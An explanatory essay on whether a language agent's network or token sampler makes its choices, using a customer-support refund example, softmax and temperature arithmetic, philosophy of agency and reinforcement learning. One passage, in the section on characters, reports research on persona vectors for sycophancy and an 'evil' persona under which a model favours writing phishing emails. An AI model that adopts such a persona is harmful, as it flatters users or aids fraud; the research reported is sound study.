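# Whether the neural network or the token sampler makes a language agent's choices

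## How a language agent gets from a prompt to an action

A language agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to take actions as well as write text. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change code and query databases. The model is a trained neural network whose only output is a score for every piece of text that could come next. A separate and much simpler piece of code, the sampler, turns those scores into one piece of text, usually with a random number. The agent's action therefore depends on both the network and the sampler. Deciding whether the action is the agent's own choice, and which part made it, involves engineering, decision theory and the old dispute about free will.

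Suppose a customer-support agent can issue a refund, escalate a case to a human colleague, or ask the customer a question. A customer writes that her parcel arrived broken and that she wants her money back, and the agent refunds her. An engineer then reruns the case with the same message, account history and instructions, and this time the agent escalates it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a similar support agent to explain why AI agents behave differently from run to run, and the mechanism below largely follows that account.

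### From text to scores

The network's input is text containing the developer's instructions, the refund policy, the conversation with the customer and whatever the agent has already looked up. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The next token has to come from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Layer by layer, the network turns the tokens into lists of numbers. Only the list at the last position, call it h, counts directly towards the next token. Earlier tokens feed into h through a mechanism that engineers call attention, which is how the word "broken" near the top can still make a difference at the end. Every token i in the vocabulary also has a learned list of its own, wᵢ, and a learned offset, bᵢ. Its score is

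zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

A token's score, called its logit, is high when its list wᵢ lines up well with h. The lists are fixed after training, but h depends on the text, so the same token can score high after one message and low after another.

Nothing up to this point is random. The same weights, input and arithmetic produce the same scores. Some networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but engineers disable it when they put the network to use. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it imprecise to call such a model inherently random.

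In the broken parcel example, suppose for simplicity that each of the three actions is a single token, and that the network gives "refund" a score of 2, "escalate" a score of 1 and "ask" a score of 0.

### From scores to one token

Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the sampler first has to make probabilities of them. It does this with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

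The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. T is the temperature, a number somebody sets in advance. Raising it shrinks the gaps between scores. In the parcel case, "refund" is 7.4 times as likely as "escalate" at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so "refund" stays in first place.

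| Temperature | Refund (score 2) | Escalate (score 1) | Ask (score 0) | Action if u = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | Refund |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | Escalate |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | Ask |

The sampler then selects a token, in a step called the draw. A pseudorandom number generator supplies a number u, at least 0 and less than 1. The sampler lays the probabilities end to end along the line from 0 to 1 and selects the token whose interval contains u. At T = 1, "refund" covers the line from 0 to 0.665, "escalate" runs from there to 0.910, and "ask" covers the rest. The agent refunds if u is 0.30 and escalates if u is 0.85, so a change in u is enough to produce the two runs of the broken parcel. The last column of the table keeps u at 0.85 and changes only the temperature. At T = 0.5, the "refund" interval extends to 0.867, so the agent refunds. At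 T = 2, the "escalate" interval ends at 0.814, so the agent asks a question.

The tokens have to lie along the line in a fixed order, as *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) specifies in its formal version of the same lookup. If the three actions are put in the opposite order at T = 1, "refund" covers everything from 0.335 upwards, so a u of 0.85 now produces a refund, even though the odds of each action are unchanged. A value of u corresponds to a particular action only after someone has fixed the order, which has nothing to do with the customer.

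Samplers often throw out the least likely tokens before they draw. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, including tokens that make no sense in context, so drawing from the full list can produce incoherent text. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p truncation, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set is smaller when the network is more certain. Either way, the sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues give a theoretical reason why truncation works: cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token the sampler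 might still draw has nonzero probability in the true distribution that the network approximates.

Truncation can change what the agent does. At T = 2 with u = 0.85, the agent asked a question. Setting k = 2 removes that option and gives "escalate" the interval from 0.622 to 1, so the same u now makes the agent escalate. At T = 0.5 with p = 0.8, only "refund" remains, so the agent chooses it whatever the random number is.

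Greedy decoding uses no random number and always takes the token with the highest score. With these scores, a support agent using greedy decoding refunds every time. The softmax formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that accepts a temperature of zero usually decodes greedily, or nearly so.

Some providers advise against lowering the temperature to make a model more consistent. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving it at the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may lead to looping or worse performance. Developers are also losing control of the setting on some newer models. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value that a developer sends, and it plans to return an error for them in future models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists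 the same three settings as removed from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A company that builds a support agent on one of these models writes the instructions and supplies the tools, but it can't directly set how strongly the sampler favours the more probable tokens.

The random numbers come from an ordinary algorithm. A pseudorandom number generator starts from a seed and computes a sequence of numbers that looks random for practical purposes, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal provide a demonstration that runs on a laptop. It loads two copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, and gives both the same prompt and separate generators with the same seed. Both copies sample from the top 50 tokens at a temperature of 0.8, and under matched conditions they should produce the same forty tokens in the same order. Repeating the prompt is not enough to reproduce the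 output, because each draw moves the generator on to its next number. The engineer with the broken parcel repeated the message without resetting the generator, so the first run drew 0.30 and the second drew 0.85.

This step can be correctly described in two ways. The output is a sample from a probability distribution if the state of the random number generator isn't fixed. If that state is fixed, along with the network, the text and the numerical conditions, then together they determine the output.

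### From tokens to an action

After each draw, the sampler appends the new token to the text, and the network scores the vocabulary again for the longer text. This repeats until the output is complete. In a working support agent, the output would include a structured line that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The refund isn't issued until a separate program, the agent's software, parses that line and calls the tool. The software then adds the tool's reply to the text, and the next round starts. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as an inner loop that adds tokens, inside an outer loop that turns finished outputs into actions and feeds back the results.

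A real action therefore seldom hangs on one draw. The name of a tool may take several tokens, and many agents write out some reasoning before they call anything. The probability of one particular output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text up to that point. Many different outputs lead to the same action, so the probability of the action is the sum over all of them:

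P(action) = Σ (over all outputs that the software reads as that action) Π (over the tokens of that output) p(token | text so far)

Nobody can compute this sum in full. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens. The practical way to estimate the probability of a refund is to run the agent many times and count the refunds.

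Suppose the support agent first writes either that the damage qualifies for a refund, with probability 0.75, or that the photographs are unclear, with probability 0.25. It then issues a refund with probability 0.80 after the first sentence and 0.26 after the second. The total probability of a refund is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.665, the same as before. But the draw that mattered most may now be one that selected a sentence about photographs, well before the agent chose a tool. The network also computes the probabilities for the later draw from text that includes the result of the earlier one. For a single token, the network scores the options and the sampler draws one. Over a whole action, these two steps alternate, so each depends on the results of the other.

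When an action depends on a series of choices, greedy decoding can produce an action that isn't the most probable one. For example, an agent might have three possible opening sentences with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first always leads to escalation and the other two always lead to a refund. Greedy decoding takes the first sentence and escalates every time, although a sampling agent would refund in 60 per cent of runs. Anyone who wants to say which action the network favoured therefore has to specify whether they mean the action that greedy decoding yields or the most probable action.

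Studies that rerun agents give some idea of where runs diverge. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests to agents that call tools in several steps. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (mean consistency score 0.87) but varied more in the arguments they passed to those tools (0.69). About 60 per cent of the divergence began in the first two steps. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 100 tasks, with ten runs per task for each of four models, and finds large differences between models. Runs had diverged by the second step in about half of the tasks for Llama, against 4 to 6 per cent for Claude and GPT-5. Tasks that took more steps also produced a greater number of different action sequences. If support agents resemble the ones in Yagubyan's study, two runs would more typically differ in the amount of a refund than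 in whether they refund or escalate, though the second kind of difference is easier to reason about.

### Other reasons why two runs differ

None of those figures isolates the effect of the draw, because agents also vary for reasons unrelated to the sampler. Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation into six layers. The examples below show how each layer could turn a refund into a different action.

| Layer | What it could do to the broken-parcel case |
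|---|---|
| Token sampling | The generator supplies a different u |
| Model computation and serving | The server processes the request in a different batch, and small numerical differences shift the scores |
| State and context construction | The software retrieves a different passage of the refund policy and puts it in the prompt |
| Parsing and orchestration | The refund line fails a format check, and a fallback rule escalates the case |
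| Tool and environment response | The order database has changed since the first run |
| Workflow or business consequence | Earlier differences add up, and the case ends with a different team |

The effects of the other layers appear in the last one, and Hydari and Iqbal distinguish these effects from their sources. Only the first layer is token sampling. Fixing the seed controls just that layer, because a seed cannot keep a database row from changing or stop a tool from timing out.

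*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) draws a coarser distinction, between intentional randomness from sampling at a temperature and unintentional randomness from servers and hardware. The unintentional kind is not negligible. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found low consistency of outcomes across 15 models with the temperature set to zero wherever the provider allowed it. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in tool outputs can also send an agent down different paths, even when its decoding is deterministic.

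An experiment must be designed carefully to isolate the effect of sampling on an agent's choices. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, comes close by using the same database and user prompt on every trial, so that only the sampling of messages is meant to vary. However, a language model also plays the customer, and its messages are sampled too. An agent that grants a refund in one trial and refuses it in the next may have been replying to different customer messages.

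A more direct method is to change the sampling and observe the actions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) compares clinical agents at a near-greedy setting and under ordinary sampling over repeated runs. For the model Qwen, requests for medical services diverged in 3 of 10 groups of runs at the near-greedy setting and in all 10 under sampling, while its observation tasks never diverged at either setting. This is fairly good evidence that random draws can change an agent's actions as well as its wording, at least on some tasks, though the groups were small and the study explicitly does not claim a general rate. Another model, Llama, diverged at the near-greedy setting in all ten ordering groups that it passed at least once, so reducing randomness does not make every agent consistent.

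The broken-parcel example leaves these complications out. In both runs, the server returned the same scores, the database did not change and the software parsed the output correctly. The only difference was u, which was 0.30 in one run and 0.85 in the other. That alone does not show that u made the choice, because a change in the network's scores could also have changed the result. If "refund" had scored 4 instead of 2, its probability at T = 1 would have been 0.936, and the customer would have received a refund even with u at 0.85.

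The network's scores, at a temperature that someone else had set, gave the three options probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The sampler then drew the option that sent the case to a human colleague. The question is what made that choice: the network, the sampler, the whole system that contains them both, or nothing at all.

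## What it can mean to make the choice

People can agree on every step that led to the escalation and still disagree about what made the choice. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "makes the choice", which covers four different things: weighing the options, settling which one the agent takes, using reasons to guide the outcome, and owning the outcome as one's act. In an ordinary human decision, one person does all four, so nobody needs to separate them. A language agent divides them among different pieces of software.

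### Four notions

Something weighs the options if it gives each one a value that depends on the considerations for and against it, and those values affect what happens next. Weighing in this sense doesn't require consciousness or understanding. In the support agent, only the network weighs the options. The word "broken" raises the score of a refund, and that score would presumably be lower if the customer had written that she no longer liked the colour.

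Something settles which option the agent takes if several options are possible before it operates and only one is possible afterwards. Once the scores and the temperature are fixed, but before u is, all three actions are still possible. The draw leaves only one, so in this thin sense it settles which action the agent takes.

Reasons guide the outcome if different reasons would have led, in a suitable way, to a different outcome. The network can weigh reasons without those reasons guiding the outcome. Suppose an engineer replaced the sampler with code that ignored the scores and picked one of the three actions with equal probability. The network would weigh the options as before, but the customer's complaint would make no difference to what she got. With the ordinary sampler, the complaint does make a difference, but only to the probability of each action. Guidance therefore requires both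 the network and the sampler. It explains why the agent refunds more often than it escalates, but not why this run ended in escalation.

An agent owns an outcome if the outcome counts as something the agent did, rather than something that happened to it or that someone else used it to do. Philosophers disagree about what makes an outcome count. Two common marks of ownership are that the agent's own way of deciding produced the outcome, and that the agent then treats the outcome as its own act, for instance by explaining or correcting it. A language agent has a version of the second mark because a loop feeds the drawn tokens back into the network, and everything the network computes later builds on them. Neither the network nor the sampler contains that loop, so if anything owns the escalation, it is more likely to be the whole system, or the character the customer thinks she is talking to.

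### Settling as something an agent does

Settling has a much stronger sense in *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, a 2012 book by the philosopher Helen Steward. In *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward (2014) contrasts an agent with a brick that breaks a window. The brick causes the damage, but only because something caused it to do so. A true agent can settle whether at least some propositions will be true, which she can't do if something else has already determined the answer. Earlier events may influence her, but she still has to turn that influence into activity, and the details are at her discretion.

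Steward concludes that determinism would rule out all agency, not only free will. According to Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Steward's claim covers activities such as dancing, making a decision and absent-mindedly scratching one's head, and agents such as cows and spiders. Agency in this sense doesn't require deliberation, since, as Steward points out, people do many things without choosing or deciding to.

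A sampling agent seems to fit this picture better than most machines do, but its final step involves no discretion. The network's scores influence the action without determining it, and the sampler then turns that influence into an action. Given u, the sampler has to return the token it returns, much as the brick has to break the window.

On Steward's view, a truly random u wouldn't be enough to make the draw an agent's choice. She accepts that chance at the level of particles doesn't by itself explain how agency is possible. Such chance removes the threat that the past fixes what happens now, but the parts of a system might still fix what the whole does. In response to this second threat, she proposes that a whole can affect its own parts in ways that don't reduce to parts affecting one another, though she concedes that the proposal needs much more work. Engineers can describe a language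 agent entirely as parts acting on parts, so on her view the draw can settle whether to refund or escalate without any agent having settled it.

Compatibilists, who think that agency can exist in a deterministic world, reject Steward's requirement. *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* agrees with her that one weak compatibilist account of settling fails, but argues that compatibilists can give a stronger one. If so, an agent whose output is fully determined may still settle what it does, and the randomness of the sampler's draw is no longer a reason to think that the draw makes the choice.

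The two camps disagree sharply about greedy decoding. Steward requires that a particular action need not have occurred. Small numerical differences between servers aside, the text and the network fix what a greedy support agent does, so for her its refund would not be an action at all. She doesn't require a live alternative, since she allows that a person with strong enough preferences might find the alternative inconceivable. A compatibilist can reply that the greedy agent has the better claim to choose, because nothing random comes between its scores and its action.

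### Picking and choosing

Choosing also has a strict sense, which comes from "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Sunstein quotes their definition in *Picking vs. Choosing*: people choose when differences in their preferences determine which alternative they take. They pick when their preferences are symmetrical. Ullmann-Margalit illustrates picking with a bowl of candies that look identical. Someone offered a candy would rather have one than none, but has no reason to take any particular one. Pettigrew explains in a review of *Normal Rationality* that picking is more common than it sounds, because the differences people know about often have no bearing on value.

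If the scores are preferences, the escalation fits neither definition. The agent didn't pick, because the scores weren't equal (2 for a refund and 1 for escalation), and it didn't choose, because the refund had the higher score. In sampling, the differences in score set the odds, and a number unrelated to the scores then determines the action. This is picking when the scores are equal, and it becomes choosing as the temperature approaches zero. Most sampled actions fall between these limits, where the 1977 paper's two terms don't apply cleanly.

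The network's scores may not be preferences. A network that learned from the records of human support staff might give escalation a probability of 0.245 because about a quarter of the staff escalated such cases. The number would then describe the staff's behavior, and the sampler would not be overriding a preference of the network's.

People often deal with ties by deciding in advance how to break them. Pettigrew gives the example of a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup, and he warns against inferring that she prefers it to the others. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, distinguishes four ways to proceed when reasons fail to single out an option: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. Someone who randomises may have a good reason to toss a coin but no reason to favour the side that comes up. The support agent has no such reason of its own for randomising,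 because the company that installed the sampler made that decision.

Randomising still leaves some picking to do. In a lecture on lotteries, hosted online by the Tanner Lectures (2024), Jon Elster gives the example of a divorcing couple who flip a coin for custody of their children. Before the flip, they have to match each side of the coin with a parent. Another lottery could do the matching, but that lottery would need its own matching, so eventually somebody has to pick. In the sampler, the arbitrary order of the tokens along the number line determines which random numbers match which token.

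### How much selecting the draw does

Information theory offers a way to divide the work between the network and the sampler. A bit is the amount of selection that cuts a set of equally likely options in half. When the options have unequal probabilities, the selection left to the draw, on average, is the entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A draw from 100,000 equally likely tokens makes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6, bits of selection. With the refund probabilities at T = 1, the sampler's draw makes only 0.665 × 0.59 + 0.245 × 2.03 + 0.090 × 3.47 = 1.2 bits. The network has made the other 15.4 bits at that temperature, or about 93 per cent of the total.

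| What the sampler works with | Bits left to the draw |
|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens, equally likely | 16.6 |
| Refund case at T = 2 | 1.47 |
| Refund case at T = 1 | 1.20 |
| Two actions at even odds | 1.00 |
| Refund case at T = 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Two actions at 0.999 to 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 |

When the network gives two actions probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, switching to greedy decoding would change about one run in a thousand, so it is natural to say that the network decided and the sampler carried out the decision. At even odds, reasons narrow the field to two actions but favor neither, so the last step is picking. No threshold separates these cases, because guidance by reasons comes in degrees. Settling which action is taken is all or nothing, and in both cases the draw does this by closing off one of two open options.

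The averages also hide rare cases. When the sampler draws an action with a probability of 0.001, that draw supplies almost 10 bits of selection. An agent that handled a thousand such cases a day would have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one of these actions each day. An engineer who found one in the logs would probably call it a slip and look for its cause in the draw.

The split between network and sampler depends on which options the calculation starts from, so these figures do not measure authorship. Most of the 100,000 tokens are fragments that nobody would consider as a reply to the customer. If the calculation starts from the three sensible actions instead, a choice among them with equal odds amounts to 1.58 bits. The network then accounts for only 0.38 bits, and its share falls from 93 to 24 per cent although nothing in the run has changed. Changing the temperature also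 changes the figures, even though the network's scores stay the same.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which action has which probability. If "refund" and "ask" swapped probabilities, the agent would answer most reports of broken parcels with a question, but the entropy of the draw would still be 1.2 bits. A program that kept the first three tokens in alphabetical order and deleted the rest would remove about 15 bits without evaluating any token. To find out whether the network is the author of an action, one has to know why it produced those probabilities, which can't be worked out from the number of bits.

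### The network and the sampler

The argument for calling the network the chooser is that it does the weighing. Only the network processes the complaint, and different scores from it could have led to a different action.

Some evidence suggests that a network can also represent an outcome before the sampler draws the tokens that express it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with one that ended in "grab it". A pattern of internal activity that stands for "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the new line began, and then raised the probability of words that led up to "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a pattern performs essential functions of an intention. If a support agent formed a plan to refund in the same way, the result of the later draw of the tool's name would be nearly settled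 in advance. But a rhyme is weak evidence about tool calls, and a plan that makes some words more likely still leaves the sampler to draw them.

The main objection is that the network never picks an option. It produced the same list of scores in the refund run and the escalation run, and that list included all three actions. If the network chose something, it chose the same thing both times, so it can't have chosen escalation over a refund.

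A committee that fills a post by lottery is in a similar position. It reads three applications and gives the applicants 66, 25 and 9 tickets out of a hundred, and the applicant with 25 tickets wins. The committee's reasons guided the odds, but the lottery determined who got the post. The committee would mislead the strongest applicant equally by telling her that it had preferred the winner or that the appointment was none of its doing. She would be right to complain to the committee, because it decided to hold a lottery and abide by the result.

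The committee is therefore responsible for an outcome that it didn't choose over the alternatives. The network isn't responsible in that way, because although it set the odds, it didn't decide to hold a lottery and couldn't have refused. The companies that build and run the agent are closer in this respect to the committee, or to the hospital administrators in Elster's lecture who might allocate kidneys by lot.

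The argument that the sampler makes the choice is that only u differed between the two runs, so the draw explains why the same customer message led to different actions. But the sampler has no information about what the actions are. It takes a list of numbers and returns a position in the list, and it would do the same if the positions stood for chess moves.

A person, Ana, could replace the random number generator. Suppose she has read the complaint and understands what each action would mean for the customer. If her job is to roll dice and report a number, her understanding has no effect and the agent works as before.

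Now suppose Ana can report any number she likes but can't see the intervals. Her report settles the case, perhaps even in Steward's strong sense, since Ana is an agent and could have named a different number. But if she picks 0.85 and this leads to escalation, she still hasn't chosen escalation.

In the final arrangement, Ana can see the intervals when she names a number. She can now name 0.85 because she thinks a colleague should look at the photographs, and the network's scores become advice that she may ignore. This is the only arrangement in which whoever supplies the number makes the choice. If Ana happened to escalate about a quarter of such cases, a log of her results might look the same as the sampler's.

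So a part in the sampler's position can make the choice as long as it responds to reasons for and against the options, but the real sampler responds only to the options' probabilities.

### The whole system

When a person decides something, we normally credit the decision to her rather than to a region of her brain. The same usage favours crediting a language agent's choices to the whole system, which uses the network to weigh the options, the sampler to settle on one, and the loop to continue from the result.

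Greedy decoding supports this candidate, even though the sampler then only finds the largest number in a list, which looks too trivial to count as part of a decision. If an engineer changed that line of code to find the smallest number, the same network would produce very different behaviour. The scores alone don't make the agent refund anyone. A high score leads to an action because the sampler selects the highest-scoring token, in keeping with how engineers trained the network.

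Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies these with virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. The thread includes the tokens the sampler draws, so each draw helps shape the agent for the rest of the conversation.

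Beckmann and Butlin prefer what they call the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation. They argue that the network stores internal results for every token and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to these earlier results (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, across 100 earlier positions). They are replying to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who holds that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that the lasting partner users seem to meet is an illusion.

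One detail of their account counts against including the draw in the agent. When a conversation moves to another server, that server usually rebuilds the stored results by processing the transcript again. It reads the old tokens without drawing any, and still arrives at almost exactly the same internal states. Those states would therefore be the same if an engineer had typed the tokens in at the same places. A draw affects what follows only through the token it adds to the text. If Beckmann and Butlin are right about where the mind is, the sampler gives the mind tokens to process but may not be part of it.

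A more general objection is that the whole-system view includes too much. If every part that contributed belongs to the chooser, so does the developer who set the temperature, because a change from T = 1 to T = 2 would have turned the escalation into a question. Defenders of the view need a reason to include only the network, the sampler and the loop, and the best one is probably the feedback between them. Within a single run, the network's scores affect the draw and the draw affects the next scores, whereas an ordinary temperature setting stays the same whatever happens in the conversation. This feedback gives the system a boundary, but it doesn't show that the system can choose.

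### The character

The customer knows nothing about samplers, and as far as she can tell, a polite assistant read her complaint and passed it to a colleague. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, argue that characters like this assistant exist and have beliefs, desires and intentions. They treat a character as a real pattern, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for something that people have to recognise to predict a system efficiently. They say the user and the model produce the character together, as two players do in Dungeons & Dragons, where speech, mannerisms and rolls of the dice all contribute to a character.

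Keeling and Street's passing comparison to the dice in a role-playing game is useful. When a roll lets a bard escape from a dungeon, the players credit the bard with the escape, not the dice. An outcome can apparently count as the character's own even when chance settled it. However, the dice usually determine whether an attempt succeeds, after the player has decided what the bard attempts, whereas the random draw in a language agent determines what the assistant attempts.

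Research on networks' internal activity provides firmer evidence for characters. Beckmann and Butlin review work on persona vectors, directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding activity along one of these directions changes the model's behaviour across unrelated topics. The intervention works best in a narrow band of middle layers and has essentially no effect in the late ones. This suggests that a character shapes the agent's behaviour before the network computes its final scores, and so before the sampler draws a token.

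Gilg and colleagues studied a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the default assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under an "evil" persona, it becomes strongly active for phishing. If choosing depends on preferences, as Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's definition implies, these results support the view that the character makes the choice rather than the network, because one network can produce characters with conflicting preferences.

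Even so, a persona that acts through the scores affects only the odds. The assistant that refunded the customer and the assistant that escalated her case had the same persona vectors up to the draw. Keeling and Street mention a rival view from Shanahan and colleagues, in which the model maintains many possible characters and the conversation gradually narrows them down. On this view, the draw helps to determine which character the customer meets. A character that emerges only as a result of the draw can't have made the choice that the draw settled. A stable assistant persona avoids this problem because it exists before the draw, but it faces the same objection as the network, since it was the same in both runs.

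### Nothing at all

Perhaps nothing chose the escalation. The network gave a refund the higher score, nothing in the sampler favoured any action, and combining the two adds no reason to escalate rather than refund. This argument succeeds for the escalation run if choosing requires that a difference in preferences determine the outcome.

The escalation may still be somebody's act even if nobody chose it. Someone who takes a candy from Ullmann-Margalit's bowl hasn't chosen it over the others, but she did take it, and she should apologise if it belonged to somebody else. Steward's unthinking and habitual actions likewise belong to the people who perform them, even when no choice came first. To show that the escalation was nobody's act, one would have to show that the system isn't an agent at all, and the randomness of the draw can't establish that.

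The refund run is harder to reconcile with this position. In that run the agent took the action with the highest score, and the customer got her money at least partly because her parcel had arrived broken. Someone could deny that a choice occurred in either run, but would then have to explain why a process that takes the best-supported action in two runs out of three never amounts to choosing. Saying instead that the agent chose the refund but not the escalation means accepting that the same mechanism, working from the same scores, makes a choice when u is 0.30 but not when u is 0.85.

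## The policy and its randomness in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. By its definitions, the support agent made a choice in both runs (u = 0.30 and u = 0.85). Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language agents, so how it treats random draws affects the network's scores as well as the terms used to describe the agent's choices.

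Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent receives a state s and selects an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a new state. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. For the support agent, the state is the text so far. Its policy at T = 1 is π(refund|s) = 0.665, π(escalate|s) = 0.245 and π(ask|s) = 0.090.

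Temperature and truncation affect these probabilities, so they belong to the policy too. The policy therefore includes the network and most of what the sampler does, leaving out only the random number. Some researchers have made truncation part of training. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), the training algorithm gives zero probability to every token outside a top-p set computed from an older copy of the policy.

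The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes actions as the signal that represents "the choices made by the agent". Any action drawn from the policy therefore counts as the agent's choice, and the notation cannot express an action that the agent took without choosing it. This is weak evidence about whether the network or the sampler makes the choice, because Sutton and Barto apply the same terms to the voltages that a program sends to a robot's motors. They explain in a footnote that they replaced the engineers' terms "controller" and "control signal" with "agent" and "action" so that more readers would understand.

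### Learning from the action drawn

Policy gradient methods train an agent by adjusting the network's weights, θ, in the direction that raises the expected total reward, J:

∇J(θ) ∝ E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s,a) ]

∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of action a in state s. A(s,a) is the advantage, which measures how much better a is than the policy's average in that state. E is the average over the states and actions that occur when the agent follows its policy. The training software estimates this average from sample runs. The sampler draws an action, and the software records the reward, then raises the probability of that action if the advantage is positive or lowers it if negative.

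Suppose the software could adjust the three scores in the parcel case directly. With T = 1, the gradient of log π(a|s) is 1 − π(a|s) with respect to the drawn action's score and −π(b|s) with respect to the score of every other action b. If the sampler draws "escalate" and the update uses an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the score for escalation rises from 1 to 1.38 and the other two fall slightly. The probability of escalation rises from 0.245 to 0.388. With an advantage of −1, it would fall to 0.141.

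If u had been 0.30, the same update would have applied to the refund. A random number can therefore have a lasting effect on the network during training, while in a finished agent it affects only the text. The software adjusts the network, even though the draw selected the action, because the sampler has no weights.

Policy gradient training credits the drawn action as a way of estimating a sum over all the actions available in a state, so the credit doesn't show that the network was responsible for that particular action. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* derives the formula from this sum, in which each action has its own value. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a|s) turns the sum into an average over draws, which a single draw can estimate. The chapter also mentions an all-actions method, which updates the policy from estimated values for every action, including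 those the sampler didn't draw. If the estimates are accurate, both methods push the weights in the same direction on average, so a trainer with good enough estimates could do without crediting the drawn action.

Training can also favour an action for reasons unrelated to its merits. Suppose a refund and an escalation each earn a reward of 1, and a question earns 0. The policy's average reward is then 0.910. Each score changes on average in proportion to π(a|s) × (r(a) − 0.910), which is 0.060 for the refund and 0.022 for the escalation. The refund's score rises faster, although a refund is no better than an escalation. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that policies trained this way routinely produce only a few of several comparably good outcomes, and attributes this to the objective itself as well as to commonly cited causes such as too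 little exploration. A trained agent that refunds 95 per cent of the time may do so partly because refunds were already more likely when training began.

### When the target is a distribution

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the network as it was before this stage of training. If x is the prompt, y is a complete output and r(x,y) is its reward, the objective becomes

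E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs drawn from π. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. The objective can be rearranged as −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

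The formula shifts the reference model's probabilities towards outputs with higher rewards. In the parcel case, suppose the reference model has the same probabilities as before, and that escalating earns a reward of 1 while the other actions earn 0.

| Policy | Refund (reward 0) | Escalate (reward 1) | Ask (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |
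| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.259 | 0.705 | 0.035 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.00002 |

At β = 1, an agent that always escalated would earn a reward of 1 and incur a penalty of 1.41, for a total of −0.41. The unchanged reference model would score 0.245. The optimal policy scores 0.351 and chooses randomly among actions, issuing refunds as often as it escalates. No policy that always takes the same action would score as well. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the general result that the optimal policy assigns every action some probability if the reference model does.

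This solution long predates language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its exponential form to statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s, much of which language-model researchers later rediscovered. For agents that act over many steps, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula but replaces the immediate reward with the action's long-run value.

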